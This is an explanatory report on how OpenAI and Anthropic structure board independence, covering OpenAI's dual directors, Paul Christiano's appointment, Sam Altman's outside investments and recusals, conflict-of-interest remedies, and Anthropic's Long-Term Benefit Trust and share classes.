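In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. These incidents are evidence of weak safety practices, but not of what the directors considered, because a board that doesn't put profit first can still fail to prevent an accident if it knows too little.

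### Training from the company they supervise

Paragraph 21 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe each board. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who specialise in corporate and nonprofit governance provide the training. The compliance officer works for the company that the Foundation is supposed to control, and the paragraph does not specify who chooses the lawyers.

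Much of the training is probably uncontroversial. Anyone competent can explain that directors must disclose their conflicts and protect confidential information. It is harder to teach directors when the Foundation should resist OpenAI Group, for instance by hiring its own lawyers or refusing to approve a share issue. An employee of OpenAI Group may be reluctant to teach this, especially with the chief executive, who sits on both boards, in the room.

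The training's stated aim is to ensure that dual directors' duties are "to the mission, not to private or other interests". This also simplifies the law. It is correct for the Foundation and for safety decisions at OpenAI Group, but on ordinary business OpenAI Group's directors must also consider its shareholders. The training would need to explain which rule applies in which meeting, because a director who balanced the mission against other interests at the Foundation would be neglecting her duty there.

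*Not For Private Gain* presumed that the training had taken place, though it found no public confirmation and did not expect any. It also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own legal counsel. If so, that lawyer could run an extra training session for all the Foundation's directors, including those who sit only on its board, whom paragraph 21 does not cover.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

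On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would also join OpenAI Group's board, but the Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer there. A full seat would have made him the tenth director to serve on both boards.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later worked for the US AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. His work there included evaluating advanced models for capabilities that affect national security. The Foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI, but Axios referred to that job in the past tense.

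The recusal terms in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, which presuppose that he continues, keep him out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at CAISI. Federal criminal law generally forbids government employees to work on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they direct, so he probably had little choice about staying out of OpenAI matters. Staying out of evaluations of other companies' models goes further, but makes sense because a poor result for a competitor's model could help OpenAI.

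These terms restrict only his work for the government, so on the SSC he can vote on any model, including one that CAISI has tested. The terms also leave open what he should do with confidential information from earlier evaluations. He might know, for example, that a competitor's model had a dangerous flaw, and then have to vote on an OpenAI model with a similar design. Telling the committee could break a confidence, but his colleagues might not otherwise learn of the danger. He could ask CAISI for permission to speak, or urge the committee to run the relevant test without explaining why.

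In his own statement, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by behaviour it can verify. He also listed slowing development, where necessary, among the steps developers can take on their own.

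Christiano has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, but his vote could count for more on the Safety and Security Committee. If the three directors from both the nonprofit and business boards whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024 still serve, he and Kolter hold two of its five votes and need only one more for a majority.

### Is a newcomer a "current" director?

The agreements gave the Foundation until late October 2026 to have a second director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The California Attorney General's memorandum, which calls the Foundation the NFP, requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the SSC's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means in office when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the directors already on both boards would have had to give up a seat at OpenAI Group.

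OpenAI's description supports this strict reading. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which suggests a director leaving OpenAI Group's board rather than a newcomer. But "current" could also mean in office at the deadline, as Christiano was.

Delaware's version of the condition is easier to satisfy. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Christiano and Kolter clearly meet this condition.

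OpenAI's critics have not insisted on the strict reading of California's wording. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain treated the requirement as a chance to appoint a new director with relevant expertise. A year after the agreements, the *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, "but just barely". The OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general but did not claim that the appointment fulfilled this requirement.

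All nine dual directors were still on both boards when the deadline passed, so on the strict reading OpenAI missed it. This made little difference to the balance of the Foundation's board. Nine of its 11 directors are now dual directors. If one of them had left OpenAI Group's board and nobody had joined the Foundation's, it would have been eight of ten. A newcomer may also find it easier to challenge OpenAI Group than someone who recently helped to run it.

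A foundation-only majority would require much larger changes. The Foundation could move four of the dual directors off OpenAI Group's board, which would leave six foundation-only directors and five dual ones. If it kept all nine dual directors, it would have to recruit eight more foundation-only directors.

### The Foundation's stake in OpenAI's success

Even if no one sat on both boards, the Foundation's directors would have a financial reason to want OpenAI Group to prosper. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it had about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a delayed launch reduced the share price by 2%, the Foundation would lose about $2.8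 billion on paper. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

The directors would not lose this money personally, but a conscientious director might still worry about losing it, because it could pay for research into diseases. The mission-only rule seems to forbid her to consider it in a safety decision, because the Foundation is a shareholder and the value of its shares is one of the financial interests the rule excludes. She could argue that the Foundation's grants also serve the mission. If the other directors agreed, the share price would again become relevant to safety decisions.

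The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI, the Foundation gets these shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares it gets. A tenfold rise from $500 billion would make the existing shares worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

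The argument depends on what a director thinks will determine the share price in 2040, when the warrant expires. A three-month delay in 2026 might hardly affect it, while a disaster that ruined the company would make the warrant worthless. But some people expect that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will capture most of the market. A director who agreed might think three months could decide whether the warrant ever paid off.

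The warrant gives a clearer incentive to take risks. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly raise the share price ninefold, while a bolder one would be equally likely to raise it threefold or fifteenfold. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth the same on average under either strategy, but the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious one and have a 50% chance of paying out under the bolder one.

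Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant could give the Foundation. If the $26.8 billion in the tax filing refers to the warrant, the warrant made up about a sixth of the Foundation's holding. In that case, the ordinary shares are probably the stronger influence, because their value changes with every funding round and would change daily after a listing.

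The Foundation could reduce this influence by selling shares and investing elsewhere. Its right to appoint OpenAI Group's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. Bracy warned investors that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. That would be a risk for investors, because the people in control would no longer share their losses. But selling the stake would make the Foundation more independent in safety decisions. Until the sale was complete, though, the Foundation would have a strong interest in a high share price.

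### Who can remove OpenAI Group's directors

Both the Foundation and shareholders can remove OpenAI Group's directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote, and investors cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's account of the charter. On a board of nine, the limit is three directors.

The Foundation's ordinary shares make it hard for investors to remove a director it supports. With the ownership stakes of October 2025 and one vote per share, they would need about 90% of all the other shares. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could block the removal by siding with the Foundation. If the Foundation had sold its stake, two-thirds of the investors' shares would be enough. Selling would therefore make the Foundation less dependent on OpenAI's success, but it would also make the directors it appoints easier to remove.

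Investors cannot choose a removed director's replacement, so the Foundation could fill the seat with someone who held the same views. The threat of removal may still worry a director who values her position. It does not apply to Kolter or Christiano, who have no seat on OpenAI Group's board. Their positions depend on the Foundation's directors, who choose one another and most of whom sit on both boards.

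The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to remove OpenAI Group's directors. If the Group's board neglected the mission, nine of the 11 people responsible for replacing it would sit on it themselves. Not For Private Gain warned that if directors who sit on both boards were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint and remove would be "effectively meaningless" as nonprofit control. It would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

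### Shared directors or separate boards

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who sit on both boards can pass information between them quickly. A director who learns at an OpenAI Group meeting that managers have moved a launch up by a month can tell the Foundation the same day, while a separate board might have to wait for managers to brief it.

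Shared directors also make deadlock less likely. Under paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell major assets or, with some exceptions, to create new shares that carry the right to vote on directors. Two boards with no members in common could argue over a deal until the outside party withdrew.

The Foundation's approval is useful only if the Foundation might refuse. When nine of the 11 people who approve a deal have already considered it as OpenAI Group's directors, a second vote is unlikely to reveal anything they missed. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical, with members who largely defer to Sam Altman. By contrast, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that nobody had pushed back when the SSC asked for delays. Neither is strong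 evidence about the dual directors, because the first is a journalist's judgment and the second concerns a committee whose chair is not a dual director.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same case. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that does research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders overlook the Foundation's duty to supervise the company. Taylor may only have meant that the Foundation does not run a laboratory, which is true, but he did not mention the Foundation's power to stop a release.

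The Foundation can get information about OpenAI Group with fewer dual directors. Other foundation-only directors could observe the company's board meetings, as Kolter and Christiano already do. Three or four dual directors could explain the company's plans to the Foundation's board while making up only a minority of it.

Even with its present board, the Foundation could let Kolter and Christiano handle its dealings with OpenAI Group, much as the court in *Weinberger* suggested for UOP. Both are AI researchers, so they would need their own lawyers and bankers to judge whether issuing shares was fair to the charity.

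## What happens when a director has a conflict?

The five common remedies for a director's conflict of interest are, from roughly weakest to strongest, disclosure, recusal, approval by directors without an interest, divestment and resignation. In *Weinberger v. UOP*, the Delaware Supreme Court suggested a version of the third, in which directors with no stake in a deal negotiate it. OpenAI's leaders have relied on most of these remedies, and the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit showed how some worked in practice.

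### The five remedies

Suppose a director of an AI developer owns a tenth of a data-centre company that wants to rent space to the developer. If she discloses her shares, the other directors know to treat her praise for the company with caution and can ask for rival offers. But she still owns the shares and can still vote on the deal. Her disclosure is also much less useful if she says only that she owns some shares than if she says they make up half her wealth.

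A director who recuses herself gives up her vote and, if the board is strict, her place in the discussion. But she may already have influenced the decision by suggesting the deal, choosing the staff who assessed it or telling them what price sounded fair.

The third remedy requires directors with no interest in the deal to examine and approve it themselves. Under section 144 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, their approval can protect the deal from a lawsuit if they know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal. Disinterested directors may still get their facts from people who work for the conflicted person.

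Divestment, usually a sale of the shares, ends a director's financial interest in later decisions but cannot fix decisions made before it. Shares in a private company have few buyers, so selling them can be slow. Divestment also does not resolve a conflict that comes from a marriage or friendship.

A director can end a conflict by resigning from the AI developer's board, even if the conflict affects everything the board does, but the board then loses her knowledge. Resigning from a different position may not end it. Suppose she is also a director and shareholder of a data-centre company that leases a facility to the developer. If she left that company's board but kept her shares, she would no longer owe it loyalty, but she would still profit from the lease.

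### When recusal stops working

Recusal works much better for a conflict over a single contract than for an ongoing one, such as when a director runs a software firm that depends on the developer's models. If that director recuses himself only when the board discusses his firm's contract, he still votes on model releases, where his conflict could do the public the most harm.

When many directors share a conflict, recusal can also leave too few to hold a meeting. Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of OpenAI Group's nine directors. If all six left the room for a release decision, three would remain. A Delaware board normally needs a majority of its members present to act, though its bylaws can lower that to as few as a third. Three directors would therefore be enough only if the bylaws set the lowest number allowed, and even then one more absence would stop the meeting. The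 board may count conflicted directors towards the minimum only if they stay in the meeting.

Recusal also depends on someone noticing the conflict in time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made around 400 investments, according to The Information. Staff would need an up-to-date list of them to know whether a start-up they were negotiating with was one of his.

### Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI

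Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and his fortune comes mainly from other companies. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The table covers the five companies for which the report gave values.

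| Company | Value of Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI | His account of his role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity | Suggested working together, then recused himself from the decision and final terms |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | A deal, terms not reported | Covered by his general statement that he recused himself |
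| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | A deal, terms not reported | Covered by the same general statement |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing contract worth over $10 billion | Covered by the same general statement |
| Reddit (online forums) | None; over $600 million when it listed in 2024 | $200 million data deal | Took part in the talks, and the board approved the terms |

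Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. How much this protected OpenAI depends on what he meant by recusal.

Altman first invested in Helion in 2015, became its chairman and put in another $375 million in 2021. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman said he was recused "on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what the recusal covered, he answered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. The recusal he described did not cover proposing and recommending the deal, which can matter as much as the vote. Altman also said he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing, which he did while chairing Helion's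 board. A general discussion of how to power data centres could have affected Helion even if nobody mentioned the company.

*Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Mint, reports that Altman wanted OpenAI to invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. At that price, his stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. Some employees doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided the internal chat channel about the deal because they feared a court might one day read their messages.

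OpenAI refused to invest, which is good evidence that its staff or directors could say no to him. But employees still had to judge an investment that would enrich their boss, and recusal from the final vote did not protect them from that.

OpenAI agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Altman testified that OpenAI had never bought any power from Helion, and the deal may cost OpenAI little if fusion fails. But Mint reported that Helion cited the contract when it sought money from investors, so the contract could make Altman richer before Helion delivered any electricity. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese digest of American reports, put Helion's valuation at $15.5 billion in June and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. It is unclear how much OpenAI's contract contributed to either figure.

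Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 while Helion and OpenAI discussed working together on a larger scale. He wrote that he would keep his financial interest and stay out of the negotiations, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board to Enable OpenAI Fusion* (2026). His departure ended his duty to get Helion a good price from OpenAI, but his shares still give him a reason to want one.

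In the Reddit deal, by contrast, Altman took part in the negotiations while he owned a large stake in Reddit. He said that the deal came out of mediation after a legal threat, that the board had asked him to help because he knew the background, and that other people were in the room. The board approved the final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", but he had not withdrawn from the negotiations, so it was approval by other directors. The board could reject a bad price, but it could not know whether another negotiator would have got a better one. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, too late to affect the 2024 negotiations.

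OpenAI handled a smaller conflict more cleanly in October 2025, when it bought Software Applications, another company on Molo's list. It disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had a passive investment in the company, named the two other executives who had led the purchase, and said that independent board committees had approved it.

The Cerebras case shows why the size of an interest matters. Cerebras has an enormous contract with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was tiny beside his other holdings. A sensible policy would require him to disclose the stake and stay out of the talks, but would not treat it as seriously as his interest in Helion.

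Some of Altman's conflicts don't involve shares of his own. OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company where he is a director but owns no equity. He owes loyalty to both companies and can't resolve the conflict by selling shares. Altman also proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company. Mint reported that his husband had invested in Stoke through what is now their family office. A policy that covered only a director's personal shareholdings would miss both ties.

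Boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from holding large outside stakes and pay them partly in the company's own shares. In 2024, OpenAI paid Altman a salary of $66,000 and gave him no equity. If it gave him shares and he sold his outside investments, he would have less reason to favour Helion, but he would lose more money when a safety review delayed a model. The usual remedy could therefore worsen his conflict over releases.

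### What other founders owned

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and then its president, testified that his stake in the company was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He also owned shares in Helion and Cerebras. *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* reported that he held the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the chipmaker.

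Altman had also given Brockman a percentage of his family office. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, warned in an email that this could give Brockman "greater allegiance" to Altman. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that," according to The American Bazaar. Whatever their effect on his loyalty, these interests would have made Brockman a poor substitute if Altman had stepped out of OpenAI's talks with Helion, because both men were Helion shareholders.

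Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, owned $4 billion of vested shares when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechYes (2026). The dismissal put the value of those shares at risk, so directors with a large stake do not always vote to protect it.

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict was a victory for Altman, but not a finding that each of his recusals was adequate.

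### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. Altman legally owned the fund, though it looked like the company's own investment arm. According to NDTV, he raised $175 million from partners such as Microsoft and made the investment decisions, and OpenAI put in no money.

In May 2024, former director Helen Toner alleged that Altman had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the fund (Fortune, 2024). In 2026, she testified more generally that she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal).

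OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and involved no personal investment or financial interest, Quartz reported. In court, Altman said that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that having anyone else as the general partner, the person who controls a fund, would have had adverse tax consequences. He also testified that he never received any money from it, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial.

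These accounts are partly compatible, because Toner complained about disclosure and OpenAI's defence is mostly about money. Altman could have owed the board an explanation even if he earned nothing from the fund. As general partner, he chose which start-ups received capital and a connection to OpenAI, and he had duties to the fund's outside investors. The board needed to know this to judge whether his choices served OpenAI. Minutes or emails showing when the directors learned of his ownership would help settle the dispute.

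A filing dated 29 March 2024 transferred formal control of the fund from Altman to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. The fund was then about three years old. The filing did not establish what the board had known during those years.

### Directors who left

OpenAI's early history shows how differently people have treated similar conflicts. Much of that history comes from Loeber, who in November 2023 pieced together the board's membership from archived web pages and tax filings.

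Holden Karnofsky, the founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, resigned from OpenAI's board in autumn 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Recusal would not have worked, because almost any plan OpenAI discussed could have helped or hurt Anthropic. He would also have had to keep each company's secrets from the other while living with one of Anthropic's founders.

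Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, left OpenAI's board in early 2023 and cited potential conflicts with his investments. A reader's comment on Loeber's essay points to a Semafor report that Altman forced Hoffman out. If that is right, a conflict of interest can also be a convenient reason to remove a director. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board even though Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used OpenAI's models and competed with its products. Loeber thought D'Angelo's conflict was more direct than Hoffman's and that D'Angelo should have resigned. Depending on its terms, a written standard would have made it easier or harder to justify treating the two men differently.

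Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink and the mother of several of his children, resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023. She gave no public reason. Musk had by then become a harsh critic of OpenAI, so a conflict of interest is a plausible explanation, but observers were guessing. It is just as unclear why Musk himself left the board in 2018. OpenAI said he left to avoid potential conflicts, while journalists reported that he had lost a struggle for control.

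Microsoft never had a voting director on OpenAI's board. After Sam Altman's return in November 2023, Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. It said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary, but competition authorities in the United States and Europe were also examining its ties to OpenAI. Microsoft could no longer observe the board's discussions, but it kept its investment and contracts, which gave it far more influence than the seat had.

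### The US ban on shared directors

American law can force a director of two competing companies to resign from one of them. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, forbids the same person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. Congress worried that such a person could pass secrets between the companies or help them avoid competing. The ban applies without proof that either happened, and disclosure or recusal is no defence.

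The ban has exceptions for small overlaps, such as when the sales on which the two companies compete make up less than 2% of either one's total sales. A director who becomes conflicted because a company enters a new market generally has a year to leave one of the positions.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act would stop someone from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI Group and Anthropic. It does not cover ordinary customers and suppliers, so it does not apply to Altman's former seat at Helion. D'Angelo's case is harder because Poe competes with ChatGPT to some extent, and whether the law applies would depend on sales figures that are not public. The statute names directors and officers but not observers, though US competition authorities have argued that companies cannot use observers to get around it.

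### What is public about OpenAI's policy

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The company had not published the policy's details by September 2026. The announcement also summarised a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal, which did not mention his outside investments.

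OpenAI's board said it had created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The public doesn't know how large an interest must be to trigger a review, whether recusal covers early discussions, or whether the committee has ever ordered anyone to sell an investment.

On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing and every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI had used since 2015. The committee was investigating whether companies use charitable money to inflate the value of businesses their leaders have invested in. Ten Republican attorneys general separately urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public.

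If OpenAI listed on a stock market, it would have to report transactions above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer or close relative has a material interest, and describe how it reviews such deals. Wallstreetcn, citing a confidential filing, reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties. Related parties include large investors such as Microsoft, so the figure doesn't measure the conflicts of Altman or other directors.

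### How a sound policy would handle a supply contract

Suppose a developer's chief executive owns 30% of a geothermal power company worth $3 billion. The company offers to supply the developer's data centres for ten years. If it wins the contract, investors will value it at $5 billion, and her stake will gain $600 million. She has a strong reason to prefer this supplier to an equally good one, even if its price is fair.

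Before talks with a supplier begin, a director who owns a stake in it would tell the board the size of her stake, any loans secured on it, and any interests her family has in the supplier. Colleagues who might take over the negotiations would make the same disclosures. She would then stay out of the whole process, including the decision to approach the supplier and informal conversations about it. The employees who assess the offer would report to an outside director, who would also review their performance on the project, so that they would not have to fear her reaction.

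Suppose a developer's chief executive owns shares in an energy supplier that wants a contract with the developer. A committee of directors with no interest in the supplier would collect rival bids, hire its own energy adviser to help compare them, and decide. It might ask for shares in the supplier as part of the deal, so that the developer would also gain if the contract raised the supplier's value. The same committee would handle late deliveries and price changes, because the chief executive would have as much reason to forgive a missed deadline as to sign the contract. If the supplier sought more contracts every few months, the committee would set a deadline for her to sell her shares or leave her job.

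### How it would handle a release decision

A hypothetical board must choose between a three-month delay and $2 billion. Its four members are the chief executive, the head of a software firm, an investor in chips and an academic. If everyone with a conflict stepped out, the academic would decide alone, using information from the chief executive's staff. A sound policy would deal with these conflicts before a model was ready.

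The board could give release decisions to a standing committee of five people without significant interests in the developer, its customers or its suppliers. The academic could join at once. The chip investor could join if she moved her money into a broad fund that did not depend heavily on AI. The head of the software firm would have to leave his job to qualify, so he would serve only on the main board. He could explain in writing how customers would use the model, but he would learn the launch date when other customers did. The chief executive could present the case for release but not vote.

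OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could work this way. If its members are the three directors named in 2024 plus Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, D'Angelo is the only one on the campaign's list of commercial ties. The other four could still review every model without him. The OpenAI Foundation could appoint a fifth member without such ties, so that the committee would still have enough people to make decisions if someone fell ill or had to step aside.

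## How do Anthropic and the listed AI developers arrange independence?

OpenAI's agreements give safety decisions to a committee, so the members' own ties matter. Anthropic's most independent people, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, are less directly involved in those decisions. They have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors, but cannot make the directors' decisions for them. Anthropic's founders control the election of the remaining directors. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have no comparable trust.

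### Who the trustees are and who chooses them

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which dates from 2023, owns a single Class T share that brings no profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. In late 2023 the Trust elected one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It now elects four of the seven directors.

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

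Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Shareholders therefore have no annual vote on the trustees. This protects the trustees from investors who want faster releases, but it also leaves few people outside the Trust able to correct a bad choice.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", which ordinarily means that the company's performance doesn't affect their finances. A trustee who owned Anthropic shares would plainly fail this test, but indirect interests are harder to classify. For example, The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index that many investment funds copy, after 15 trading days, or around the middle of December. If it joined, a trustee with savings in such a fund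 would own a very small stake in Anthropic without having chosen to, which a sensible rule would ignore.

Grants could matter more than shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and the company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. A trustee who owned no shares might still run a charity, or teach at a university, that hoped for some of this money. In *In re Oracle*, donations to Stanford helped persuade a judge that two tenured professors there were not independent, even though they gained nothing personally. The same concern would apply to a trustee whose employer sought a grant, so the Trust needs a rule about grants as well as shares.

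The trustees' standard does not automatically apply to the directors they elect. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares, and Nasdaq does not count pay for board service against their independence. A director the Trust elects could therefore lose money if Anthropic delays a model.

In early October, loops counted three such directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest.

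### Why the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive

Only Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove him, the president or any other employee, even after it had elected most of the board. NDTV Profit read the Trust's powers in the 2026 prospectus the same way.

If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was ignoring serious dangers, they could share their concerns with the four directors they elect but could not order them to act. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them. The new directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, not the Trust, so they would have to examine the evidence themselves, and Amodei would lose his job only if enough of them voted against him.

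The empty seat made this harder because, with six directors in office, the three from the Trust needed at least one other vote to dismiss anyone. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. That exception would have stopped him from breaking a tie over his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would still have failed. He could probably have broken a tie over whether to release a model. The trustees could have prevented such ties by filling the seat, which they had left empty for more than four months.

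Anthropic has presented the indirect arrangement as a source of stability. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at his company. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis.

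The extra step makes a rash dismissal less likely, but it would also give a chief executive more time to rally staff and investors against a justified one.

### The founders' vote and the seventh director

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate votes from ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
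| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |

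The members of Founder LLC are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can control 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

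The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If exactly three remained, two of them could control the vote.

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares on 30 September 2026, including some options, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 9% of the company, counting all the shares that employees and others may still receive. Lichtenberg reported that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the Class F vote.

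This arrangement also changed who controls the seventh seat. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and holders of voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Companies usually sell preferred shares of this kind to venture investors. The new structure has no separate investor seat, so all three directors whom the Trust does not choose now stand for election in the general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

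The founders can therefore choose the seventh director and, under Delaware's default rule, remove that person at any time without giving a reason. An investors' representative could once oppose the founders without needing their votes to keep her seat. Now, whoever holds the seat can keep it only if the founders support that person or fail to agree on a replacement.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. This is according to a Reuters report on the prospectus, carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* An outsider who bought most of the Class A shares would then have to wait years to replace every director open to a shareholder vote. The Trust would remain, because its Class T share has no expiry date.

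### An executive on the nominating committee

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders' 50.1% covers only three of the seven seats, so it does not give the company this status. Although Anthropic created the Trust to make its board more independent, being a controlled company exempts it from some of Nasdaq's independence rules.

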